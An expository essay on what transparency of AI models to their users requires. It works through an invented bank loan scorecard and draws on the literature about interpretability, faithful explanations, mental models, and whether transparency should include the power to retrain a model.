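# Transparency as User Understanding of an AI Model: What It Requires and How to Test It

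## Models, explanations and the people who use them

Transparency has several meanings in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term institutional transparency for how far organisations disclose such things as their training data and safety measures. In another sense, an AI model is transparent when the people who use it can understand its logic. Some writers add that users must also be able to correct the model and retrain it. A company can easily achieve the first kind of transparency without the second, since users may not understand a model even if the company publishes every file it has.

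People have wanted to understand such programs for nearly as long as the programs have existed. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a component that explained its conclusions. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from MYCIN to today's field of explainable AI. This history includes Michalski's proposal in the 1980s that people should be able to read the results of machine learning in ordinary language.

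### A loan scorecard and a neural network

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a forecast, a category or a piece of text. Specialists call the output a prediction even when it isn't a forecast. For example, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, counts a translated text as a prediction.

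In an invented example, a bank uses a scorecard to decide on loan applications. An application earns 2 points for every 10,000 of yearly income, loses 3 points for every missed payment on record, and earns 1 point for every year the applicant has lived at their current address. The bank approves applications that score 8 or more. An applicant with an income of 50,000, one missed payment and two years at their address scores 10 − 3 + 2 = 9 and gets the loan. With a second missed payment, the same applicant would score 10 − 6 + 2 = 6, and the bank would refuse.

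The point values and the pass mark are the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The bank could have picked them by hand, but more often a computer finds such numbers by training. The bank collects past loans, labels each one repaid or not repaid, and runs a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. Retraining means changing the learned parameters with new data, labels or corrections. If the bank retrained the card on recent loans and the penalty for a missed payment fell from 3 points to 2, the applicant with two missed payments would score 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 and pass. A loan officer who overrules the refusal changes that one decision without changing the model.

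Anyone who can add can follow the card. It has four parameters, and each has a meaning that fits in a short sentence. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image generators, also consists of parameters but has little else in common with the card. It passes its input through layers of small connected computing units, and most of its parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections. Nobody specifies what the units should detect; that emerges as training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image network, whose first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

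A model's size also makes it hard to understand. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with 16 billion parameters, whose makers released the weights, the training code and the mixture of training data. Anyone can therefore read the parameters, but at one per second this would take about 500 years. The reader would still learn nothing comparable to "a missed payment lowers the score by 3 points", because what one weight contributes depends on a great many others. Kimi K3, the largest open model at its release in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Reading them at the same rate would take almost 90,000 years.

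In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that people who use a simple decision model at work can understand it, persuade executives to approve it, and justify its results to shareholders and regulators. One such model is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They add that people can no longer do these things with a deep network, which has many layers.

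### Users, developers and affected persons

The loan officer who relies on the card's score is its user. The people who built and trained the card are its developers. The applicant is an affected person, someone who is subject to the decision but may never see the card. These roles can overlap. For example, a person who asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan is both a user and an affected person.

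Papers divide these groups differently. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), the "users" of a tool that helps price insurance policies include the insurer's clients, the staff who operate the tool and the company's director. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) adds the deployer, who owns a system and releases it to others. In the example, the deployer is the bank. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) works with developers, users, deployers and affected parties, and finds this division consistent with the roles in the European Union's AI Act. The narrow sense of "user" is worth keeping because a finding about loan officers may not hold for applicants. Unlike an applicant, who sees one score, an officer sees hundreds and can learn from them how the card behaves.

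These people also want different things. A developer wants to find and fix faults. According to Weller, a user may want a general sense of what the system is doing, enough to predict its behavior in unforeseen circumstances, or may want to check a single decision. Someone investigating a crash needs a complete, step-by-step record.

Weller also separates the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. When a shop explains why it recommends a product, the customer is the audience, but the shop may be the one that gains. He cites a 1978 experiment to show how little content such an explanation needs. Ellen Langer and her colleagues had researchers ask to jump the queue at a busy library copier. They succeeded 60% of the time with a bare request, 94% when they added that they were in a rush, and 93% when they added only that they had to make copies, which gave no new information. The favour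 was small, and a loan decision is more serious, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who are satisfied with an explanation have been informed by it.

### The main kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything shown to a person to convey why a model gives the outputs it does. The table lists the main kinds, with examples for the applicant the bank refused (income 50,000, two missed payments, two years at the address). The last two kinds require a language model, so in those examples the bank asks one for advice instead of using the card.

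| Kind | What the person sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The model itself, when it is simple enough to read | The card, with its point values and pass mark |
| Feature attribution | How much each input raised or lowered the output | Income +10, missed payments −6, address +2 |
| Counterfactual | A change to the input that would have changed the output | With an income of 60,000, the bank would have approved |
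| Rule | Conditions that lead to a given output | Two or more missed payments, income under 60,000, at most two years at the address: refuse |
| Concept | The part played by an idea that people already have | "Unreliable payer" counted against the application |
| Self-explanation | A language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer | "I advised refusal because of the repeated missed payments" |
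| Reasoning text | The step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer | "The income is adequate, but two missed payments suggest a pattern...", followed by "Refuse" |

Global explanations, such as the card, cover the model's behaviour as a whole, while local ones, such as the counterfactual, cover a single output. A person can work out the scorecard's attribution, counterfactual and rule by hand. With a network, a second program usually has to estimate them, and Martens and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the field responds to one program's complexity by adding another. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, often relies on approximation, so two runs on the same model and applicant can pick out different inputs as important if their random starting points differ.

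Attribution can still be useful. Weller cites a classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in its test pictures. An explanation that marked the decisive part of each image could reveal that the classifier relied on snow in the background, and a developer who saw this would know not to trust it on a picture of a wolf in summer.

Reasoning text seems the most natural kind of explanation because it reads like a person thinking on paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without reasoning text answers "sugar cube" and justifies that answer. A model with reasoning text considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rules out the pencil and the candle, and answers correctly. A reader can follow each step of the elimination, but that alone does not establish that those steps produced the answer.

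An explanation of the model may also miss the cause of a decision, because a model is usually one part of a larger system. Martens and colleagues point out that AI systems commonly add business rules and blacklists to the model's predictions. If the bank rejects everyone on a fraud list before checking their scores, even a perfect explanation of the scorecard won't tell applicants on that list why they were rejected.

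### Mental models

People who use a system form a picture of how it works, which psychologists call a mental model, and use it to predict and explain what the system does. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, give the example of a novice who believes that a computer displays whatever they type and keeps it once they press "save". The novice knows nothing about memory or disks but correctly expects to lose the work if the computer turns off before they save it.

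A functional mental model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural one covers how and why it works. A loan officer with a functional model of the scorecard knows that income helps and missed payments hurt. An officer with a structural model knows the point values and can work out any applicant's score.

The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose an officer believes that two missed payments always mean refusal. As long as applicants have modest incomes and have moved recently, this belief gives the right answer every time. But an applicant with an income of 70,000, two missed payments and two years at the address scores 14 − 6 + 2 = 10 and gets the loan. A surprise like this doesn't always correct the mistaken belief. Kulesza and colleagues cite work by Tullio and others on a system that predicted when office workers would be available. When users met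 contradictory evidence, they often tried to fit it into the mental model they already had.

Kulesza's group asked how much an explanation should contain to build a good mental model. They distinguished soundness, how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, from completeness, how much of the system the explanation covers. A leaflet that gives only the penalty for missed payments is sound but incomplete, and it becomes unsound if it also claims that the bank looks at nothing else.

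In one experiment, 17 people without a background in computer science listened to songs that a music recommender had chosen for them and received explanations on paper at one of four levels of soundness and completeness. The researchers scored each person's mental model by counting correct statements about the recommender and subtracting incorrect ones. The group with the most complete and sound explanations took three of the top four scores, and most of the group with a middling level ended up near the bottom, although the researchers had expected a middling level to work best. Seventeen people in four groups are too few to settle much, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a lay user is always better off with one simple sentence.

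### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Some papers call this correctness or fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the loan officer tells the refused applicant that the problem was unstable employment, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the card has no entry for employment. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in such a setting.

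A faithful explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output, even if the model is wrong about the world. Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with a correct argument for the right answer. If a model bases its decisions on bad grounds, a faithful explanation will show them. Martens and colleagues make a related point by distinguishing "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", two questions that an applicant might confuse. The card awards a point for each year at an address, and an explanation that reports this rule is faithful whether or not staying at one address makes people more likely to repay.

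An explanation can be faithful in this sense and still leave out important details. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman which income, job tenure and loan amount would have won approval, but withholds the fact that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. What the bank told her is true of the model. Weller uses "faithful" more strictly, to exclude explanations that hide important details, so the bank's explanation would not qualify.

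Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The fact that an explanation helps people does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

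A researcher can test an explanation by changing the input. If the explanation identifies certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the output. On the loan card, changing the applicant's employment doesn't change the score, which shows that the officer's story is false. Such tests mostly reveal failures, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and ask whether that is enough for a given use. For example, "Two missed payments mean refusal" would be accurate enough at a branch where no applicant earns much or stays long at one address, but it would mislead staff elsewhere.

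### Three questions about understanding

Suppose a loan officer has worked with a neural network and its explanations for a year, and says the system now makes sense. Whether the officer understands it depends on the answers to three questions.

Users might understand a model if they can predict most of its decisions. Understanding might instead require the ability to work through the whole calculation, a strict notion of transparency that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton has described. Or it might require the ability to correct the model and retrain it.

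Understanding the reasons someone offers in support of a refusal is different from understanding the process that ran on the bank's computers. The officer may understand the reasons well without understanding the process at all.

Researchers can measure the officer's understanding of the model by asking the officer about it, or by having the officer predict the model's output for new applications and counting the correct predictions.

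## Does transparency require that users understand and can retrain a model?

A bank that calls its loan scorecard transparent might mean that its loan officers can look it up, understand it, predict its decisions, or correct it and, in the strongest case, retrain it. Each requirement is harder for the bank to meet than the one before, and people who write about transparency disagree over which of these the term implies.

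### From available to correctable

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines transparency as humans being able to see a system's design logic, data sources and operational processes. It treats explainability, which concerns whether people can follow the logic of a decision, as a further requirement built on transparency. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that modify themselves, also defines transparency as making sources, operations and changes available for inspection. This requirement is easy to check, since a tester only has to confirm that the documents exist, but the documents can still leave out what a user needs to understand the model. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, the summary sheets that developers publish alongside their models. The cards often covered training settings and gave code examples for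 running the model, but none had any information on explainability.

Others require that the information make sense to its audience. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* takes this view of explainability and calls for easy-to-understand information that lets people challenge an outcome that harms them. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022) argue in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* that openness is not enough for transparency. It isn't strictly necessary either, since a leak can make an organisation more transparent even if it never chose to be open.

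A third group wants users to be able to predict the system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) defines transparency as a user's ability to understand and predict a system's performance, intent and reasoning, and grades it on four levels. At the lowest level, nobody knows how inputs lead to outputs, and surprises are common. At the next three, users have a coarse, then an approximate, then an accurate mental model of the system. A system can reach the top level only after tests with its end users, so publishing more documentation is not enough. The paper also mentions criteria for retraining, but places them under bias and robustness rather than transparency.

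Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020), in *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, come closest to requiring that users can retrain a model. They write about services that choose what each person sees, such as Netflix and Facebook, and their definition of transparency in practice includes options for user control. They say users should be able to choose between kinds of personalisation, give feedback and state their own goals. This gives people a say in what the service shows them, but much less power than retraining the model would. Designers can also use the paper's checklist to reveal imbalances between a system's transparency and the control it gives users, which would make little sense if control were simply part of transparency.

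### Lipton's three notions of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished between the transparency of a whole model, of its parts, and of the procedure that trains it.

The first is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. The loan card easily meets this standard. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human cognition keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model can need little work to produce one output. A decision tree, for example, reaches its output through a chain of questions. If each question has two answers and the tree is 20 questions deep, it can have 2²⁰ end points, or just over a million. Nobody can hold such a tree in mind, yet any one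 applicant passes through only 20 questions. A loan officer could therefore trace every step of a single refusal without knowing how the tree treats applicants in general.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The card passes again, but it would fail if the bank replaced income and missed payments with anonymous scores bought from a data company. Lipton warns that even readable parameters can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the loan card's point for each year at an address might shrink or vanish if the bank added the applicant's age.

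The third notion, algorithmic transparency, applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even with new data. Lipton suggests that this may give some confidence in a system that retrains itself automatically. No such proof existed for deep networks when he wrote. Of the three notions, only this one bears on retraining, and it concerns what experts can prove about retraining, not whether users may do it.

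Lipton used these distinctions to argue that, contrary to popular belief, linear models are not always more transparent than neural networks. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need almost 14 hours to compute one output of a linear model with 10,000 inputs. A network with three inputs, two units in the middle and one output has eight connection weights, and the same person could work through it in a minute or two. The network is more transparent in terms of simulatability, though perhaps not decomposability, since its middle units may not represent anything a person would recognise. Very long rule lists and very deep trees can also be harder to simulate than a compact network. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy, which makes their parts harder to interpret. Lipton concluded that a claim about interpretability means little until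 its author says which notion it refers to.

None of his three notions includes the power to change the model. However, when discussing European rules on automated decisions, he argued that a useful explanation must present reasoning that someone could show to be false, and that there should be a natural way to contest it and modify the decision if it is false. Suppose the refused applicant from the earlier example proves that one of the two missed payments belonged to somebody else. The score rises from 6 to 9, and the bank grants the loan without changing the card.

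### Scale and the interface

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised the problem of size three years earlier. It begins with what Muehlhauser took to be a common view, that testing a black box gives some confidence in it, but a system people can inspect allows further checks, including mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Systems built from logical rules are typically easier to inspect than statistical ones, but many of the most useful methods are statistical.

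The post then questions this view. A system of 200 logical rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but the comparison is much less clear with 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. People can at least query the Bayesian network for how likely a statement is, which they can't necessarily do with the rules. A footnote considers a complete computer copy of a human brain, which would still be mostly a black box even to someone who could search every bit of it. If that is right, availability doesn't seem to be enough for transparency.

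Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency is intrinsic and how much depends on the interface people use to inspect it. He left the question open, but noted that the unclear interface of a warship's missile system was part of the reason US forces shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988.

The same loan card could be presented on two different screens. One might show an officer "Refused: 6 points". The other might list the contribution of each input and let the officer change the number of missed payments and watch the score change. An officer using the second screen would learn the model far sooner. Simply displaying more numbers may not help, however. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), a usability study of a chatbot that advises shoppers, found that showing people the system's exact internal values was not enough for them to understand it. It recommends sliders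 that update the results at once and explanations with an adjustable level of detail. Because it is an early study of a single product, it can't establish how much these changes would improve understanding.

### Transparent to whom, and for what purpose

Transparency can't be a property of the model alone if the same card can be clear on one screen and obscure on another. Hayes and colleagues define transparency in terms of a particular thing, audience and purpose. It exists when information about the thing is available, accessible, understandable and relevant enough for that audience to achieve that purpose. In one of their examples, a loan applicant needs to understand the reason for a credit-scoring tool's decision to contest it. A civil society group checking the same tool for bias would need much more, such as the training data and a comparison of scores across groups of people.

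*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) surveyed end users, builders and policymakers on the importance of 13 transparency features of generative AI. End users rated citations and sources significantly higher than the other groups did, while builders rated information about usage limits higher than end users did. In a focus group, end users wanted transparency so they could check accuracy, decide how far to trust the system, and know where their data went.

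On this account, nobody can say whether transparency requires retraining without naming an audience and a purpose. An officer who has to explain refusals to applicants needs to read the card, while an analyst who has to stop it from penalising frequent movers needs to be able to change it. But the four conditions in the definition all concern information, so even if the analyst also needs power over the model, the definition gives no reason to call that power transparency.

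A drawback of this account is that a company that chooses the audience and purpose can choose ones its model already satisfies. For example, a bank could declare its card transparent to applicants for the purpose of knowing that the card exists. Hayes and colleagues limit this danger in what they call moral transparency, where the purpose must be to explain how the system supports or conflicts with relevant values, such as fairness.

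### Understanding as a set of abilities

The word "understandable" in that definition still needs explaining. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to describe understanding through what a person is able to do. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, and they sort the abilities into six clusters:

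- **Recognizing:** a hiring manager can read the output for what it is, for example that an applicant came tenth.
- **Assessing:** a person can tell when an output is inadequate or unreasonable.
- **Predicting:** a job consultant can anticipate roughly how the system will rank a client.
- **Intervening:** a person can act on the system to achieve a goal.
- **Explaining:** a person can give the causes of an output or describe how the parts produce it.
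- **Designing:** a person can specify which parts a system needs and how they work together.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone may be able to explain how the system ranks applicants but know too little about hiring to judge whether a ranking is sensible.

Retraining is a form of intervening, which Speith and colleagues divide into intervening on the input and intervening on the system. An applicant intervenes on the input by rewriting an application to include details that the system rewards. A developer intervenes on the system by changing how it processes applications, and Speith and colleagues expect this to remain largely exclusive to developers. They put intervening and explaining on the same level because neither implies the other. A person can know how to change a system without being able to put it into words, and can explain a system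 without the technical skill to change it. They also deny that training a deep network amounts to designing it, since the person who trains it doesn't specify how it works.

Speith and colleagues answer two objections to defining understanding this way. The first is that people can show an ability without understanding, by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. They reply that researchers can ask people to rephrase the explanation, or to predict the output across a range of changed cases. The second objection draws on the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who has argued that such abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what it consists in. A similar point applies to understanding, since a person who cannot speak may understand a system well but be unable to explain it aloud. Speith and colleagues reply that they want a useful working concept, which need not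 capture everything understanding is. This reply is fair for most of the abilities they list. But retraining requires access rights, data and computers, so it depends on outside circumstances far more than predicting does, and a person's inability to retrain a model shows very little about what they understand.

### The case for requiring retraining

According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), a person who has been told only why a model made one decision may be unable to say what would have happened if things had been different. Answering such questions requires some understanding of the model as a whole. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes the ability to answer "what if" questions as a better criterion than the ability to predict outputs. Anyone who can predict every output can also predict the effect of a change,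 but the reverse isn't true. An officer who knows only that each missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 3 points can predict the effect of another missed payment but can't work out the score itself.

A defender of the retraining requirement can extend this from the inputs to the model. Someone who understands the card should know how it would change if the bank trained it on different loans, and the obvious way to find out is to retrain it. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) lend some support to this in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*. They distinguish comprehension, or knowing that something is so, from enabledness, or knowing how to do something, and they hold that the two depend heavily on each other as they grow. Their example is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A learner with a little enabledness can make the song start at 77, while one with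 deep comprehension notices that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Tinkering with the program is a good way to move from the first stage to the second.

But a good way to learn something need not be a condition for knowing it. In the theory of causation behind this argument, an intervention doesn't have to be something a person could carry out. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes it as an idealised experimental manipulation, defined in terms of cause and effect without reference to human beings. Astronomers know how the tides would change if the moon were closer, and being unable to move the moon doesn't make them understand tides any less. The argument therefore supports, at most, requiring users to know what retraining would do.

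A second argument appeals to people's interest in getting errors corrected. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two responses to a refusal. Recourse means treating the decision as valid and looking for what the applicant could change, such as their income. Contestability means presuming that the decision may be wrong and looking for evidence to overturn it. An explanation that helps with recourse may not help someone who believes the bank made a mistake.

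Contesting a decision doesn't generally involve retraining, though. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) mentions control over input data, requests to revise a decision, and audits as ways for operators, affected people and third parties to challenge a system. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) goes further and does not assume that a challenge requires information about the model's internal logic, partly because the error sometimes originates elsewhere. The missed payment that belonged to somebody else was such an error, and retraining the card would not have fixed it.

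The argument is stronger for errors that recur. If the 3-point penalty is too harsh, the card will keep producing unfair refusals until somebody changes it, however many the officer overrules. This gives the officer a good reason to want the card retrained, but someone else could do it. The bank could have a desk collect such complaints and pass them to the developers. Letting officers retrain a shared card also carries a risk, because an officer who retrained it to suit one branch might make it worse for applicants at another.

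### Understanding without power, and power without understanding

The table describes four loan officers who work with the same card at branches with different rules.

| | Can retrain the card | Cannot retrain the card |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands the card** | Knows the point values, and can run the training program on new loans | Knows the point values and can work out any score, but only head office can run the training program |
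| **Does not understand the card** | Has never seen the point values, but labels past loans "repaid" or "not repaid" and presses a button that retrains the card | Sees only "approve" or "refuse" |

The main difficulty for the retraining requirement is the officer who knows the point values but can't run the training program. If transparency included the power to retrain, head office could make the card less transparent to an officer by cancelling a password, even though the officer would know as much about the card as before. It seems better to say that the officer has lost some control.

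Researchers can also vary insight and control separately in an experiment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted numbers of bikes with the help of a model, and some also saw plots of the model's internal structure. Whether or not they saw the plots, some participants had to use the model's prediction unchanged or ignore it, some could shift it by up to 50 bikes, and some could change it freely. This design would be impossible if insight and control were the same thing. However, participants could change only individual predictions, not the model, so the study doesn't directly address retraining.

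The officer with the button can retrain the model but doesn't understand it. Suppose this officer labels 500 recent loans, and the training program lowers the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 2. The officer notices only that more applications now pass. Permission and computing power don't provide the missing understanding. For example, anyone with enough hardware can retrain the open language model Instella-MoE. A grant of computing time would let many more people do so without teaching them anything about what the parameters do.

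Retraining can even destroy understanding that a user already has. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a doctor who has learned, over a year of working with an AI system, that she can trust its advice on elderly patients. An update may then make the system more accurate overall but the team less accurate. In an invented example, the old system is right for 90 of 100 elderly patients and 70 of 100 younger ones. The doctor follows its advice for the elderly patients and uses her own judgement for the younger ones, where she is right in 85 cases, so together they get 175 of 200 cases right. The updated system is right for 80 elderly and 95 younger patients, which raises its own total from 160 to 175. But if the doctor keeps to her old habit, the team's total falls to 80 + 85 = 165.

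The paper proposes adding a term to the loss that training minimises, so that developers can trade some accuracy for compatibility with what users have learned. If the doctor retrained the system herself, she and every colleague who shared it would still have to learn its new weak spots. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* extends the concern to systems that modify themselves, where each update can invalidate earlier explanations.

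That survey also treats human control as separate from transparency. Control concerns whether authorised people can inspect, redirect, interrupt and correct a system, and assessing it requires testing what happens when they try. It seems right to separate retraining from transparency in the same way. Users may have excellent reasons to want to retrain a model, and may learn a great deal by doing so, as in experiments with EluciDebug, a prototype that let people correct a text classifier. But an officer who correctly predicts how a new set of loans will change the card has given good evidence of understanding, even if somebody else runs the program.

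### What a doctor needs from a model's advice

In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) base their case for transparency in medicine on understanding alone. They focus on what doctors gain from it, whereas arguments about medical AI usually concern what doctors owe to patients. They call a model transparent if it is practical for medical practitioners, given their likely training and resources, to know the elements of its decision process that matter to their goals. It isn't enough that an AI expert could work them out.

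In Lim and colleagues' main example, a doctor favours one treatment and a model recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns that she had overlooked a genetic disposition to a disease, so she changes her mind. If she had found that the model relied on a false connection, she could have rejected its advice for a good reason. They call this critical engagement.

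A black box would leave the same doctor with a dilemma. If the model is more reliable than human practitioners, keeping to her own plan means knowingly choosing what is probably the worse option. If she defers to the model, she abandons her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it and cannot fully explain her decision. Transparency can also help when the clinician and the model agree. A nurse who has a gut feeling that a patient is in cardiac arrest might learn from the model which breathing pattern indicates it, and watch for that pattern in future patients.

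One objection is that the real reasons for a model's recommendation may be useless to a doctor. In an example that Lim and colleagues take from other ethicists, a model recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy largely because the patient likes to play badminton. They reply that developers should design models to make the relevance of such factors clear, and that badminton may stand for an active way of life, which the doctor could then discuss with the patient. The second part of this reply is weak because the doctor would be guessing what badminton stands for, and a plausible guess could mislead her as easily as inform her.

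They also consider whether any sound argument for the recommendation would be enough, even one unrelated to how the model reached it. They accept that it might sometimes be, but doubt that busy practitioners can reliably tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. So they count an added explanation as transparency only if it closely matches how the model actually works, and they leave open whether that is possible for the most capable models.

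Lim and colleagues claim that transparency is valuable, not that it is necessary, and they accept that greater accuracy could outweigh it. Urgency could also outweigh it. They cite a study of children in cardiac arrest outside hospital in which each extra minute before the ambulance arrived lowered the odds of survival to discharge by 12%, and time spent weighing a model's reasons does similar harm. They never ask that doctors be able to retrain the model. The doctor in their example needs to see why the model made its recommendation and to be free to reject it, but she revises only her own opinion.

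## Seeing a system's reasons and seeing how it runs

A doctor may know that one reason for a model's recommendation is her patient's ethnicity without knowing which version of the model ran, which patient record it read, or whether the hospital's software altered the result before it reached her screen. Transparency of reasoning means that a person can see the reasons given for an output, while transparency of operation means that they can see the process that ran, including its data, computation and actions.

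### A letter and a log

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant with an income of 50,000, two missed payments and two years at the address, and explains in a letter that the missed payments were the reason. That is true of the card the branch used, which would have given the applicant 12 points without them. But suppose head office had retrained the card a week earlier and cut the penalty for each missed payment from 3 points to 2, while the branch kept using the old version. The new card would have given the applicant 8 points, enough for the loan to be approved. The letter accurately explains the old card's result, but the applicant can't tell from it that the bank used the wrong card.

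The branch computer's log might record that at 10:42 version 6 of the card read a credit file dated 3 March, used the values 50,000, 2 and 2, returned a score of 6 and triggered a refusal. Anyone who knows that version 7 is current could see the mistake. The log doesn't include a reason for the refusal, but an officer who has the point values for version 6 could work one out because the card is simple. If the system were a neural network, the log could contain every weight and every intermediate result, and the officer could still be unable to tell that missed payments mattered.

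A stated reason may also be unfaithful, like the loan officer's story about unstable employment. We need experiments to find out whether a language model's reasoning text matches its computation.

### Other ways of dividing transparency

Philosophers and lawyers have drawn several other distinctions that only partly overlap with this one. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three things scientists might know about programs they depend on but can't fully follow. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its hardware and data. For the loan card, functional transparency would mean knowing the point values and pass mark, structural transparency would mean knowing the code that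 adds up the points, and run transparency would mean knowing the log.

Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others. Cosmologists knew what calculation two standard software packages were supposed to perform, but coding errors came to light only when a team compared the packages' results. In telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. A scientist would not find that fault by studying the algorithm and the code.

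Structural and run transparency are both forms of transparency of operation. Functional transparency is harder to classify, because someone who knows the card's rule knows both how the score arises and what counted against the applicant. Creel even counts the output of LIME as functional transparency. LIME is a program that approximates another model's behaviour around a single case and lists the inputs that mattered most. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. The diagnostic model doesn't use such a list to produce its diagnosis, so the doctor gets reasons but learns little about how the model operates. With a small neural network, by contrast, a patient person could trace every unit's response to an image and predict the network's answer without learning why those responses add up to "dog". Creel also limits her analysis to opacity that troubles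 skilled people, so a system could have all three forms of transparency and still baffle the loan officer.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi divide explanations by subject and timing to examine what European data protection law requires. An explanation can cover a system's functionality, meaning its general logic, or a specific decision, meaning the reasons and circumstances of one case. Before a decision is made, an organisation can explain only the functionality. Either kind of explanation can concern a system's reasoning or its operation. The bank's letter and its log both concern a specific decision, while the published card and its source code both concern functionality.

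*Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) draws a nearly identical distinction within what it calls functional transparency. Walmsley uses the term more broadly than Creel, for anything about a system's inner workings. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Someone with a risk score of 80% may ask why the program gave that score, or how it weighs the answers to its 137 questions in general. Anyone who knows the general weighting and a person's answers can explain that person's score. But a few extreme answers might explain one score even if the general weighting remains unclear.

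Walmsley contrasts all of this with outward transparency, which means being honest about why developers built a system, what it can do, and whether users are dealing with a machine. He mentions an airline whose Twitter chatbot told customers it was a bot only if they asked. Organisations can achieve outward transparency just by being honest, but a bank that tells applicants a computer will score them hasn't shown them the computer's reasons or how it runs.

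Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness model of agent transparency in 2014 for robots and other autonomous agents. At its lowest level, an operator sees the agent's goals, plans and current actions. The next level adds the agent's reasoning, and the highest adds its predictions and their uncertainty. The middle level corresponds fairly well to transparency of reasoning. The lowest covers only part of transparency of operation, since an operator can watch what a robot does without seeing the data or computation behind it. The predictions at the highest level fall under neither kind of transparency.

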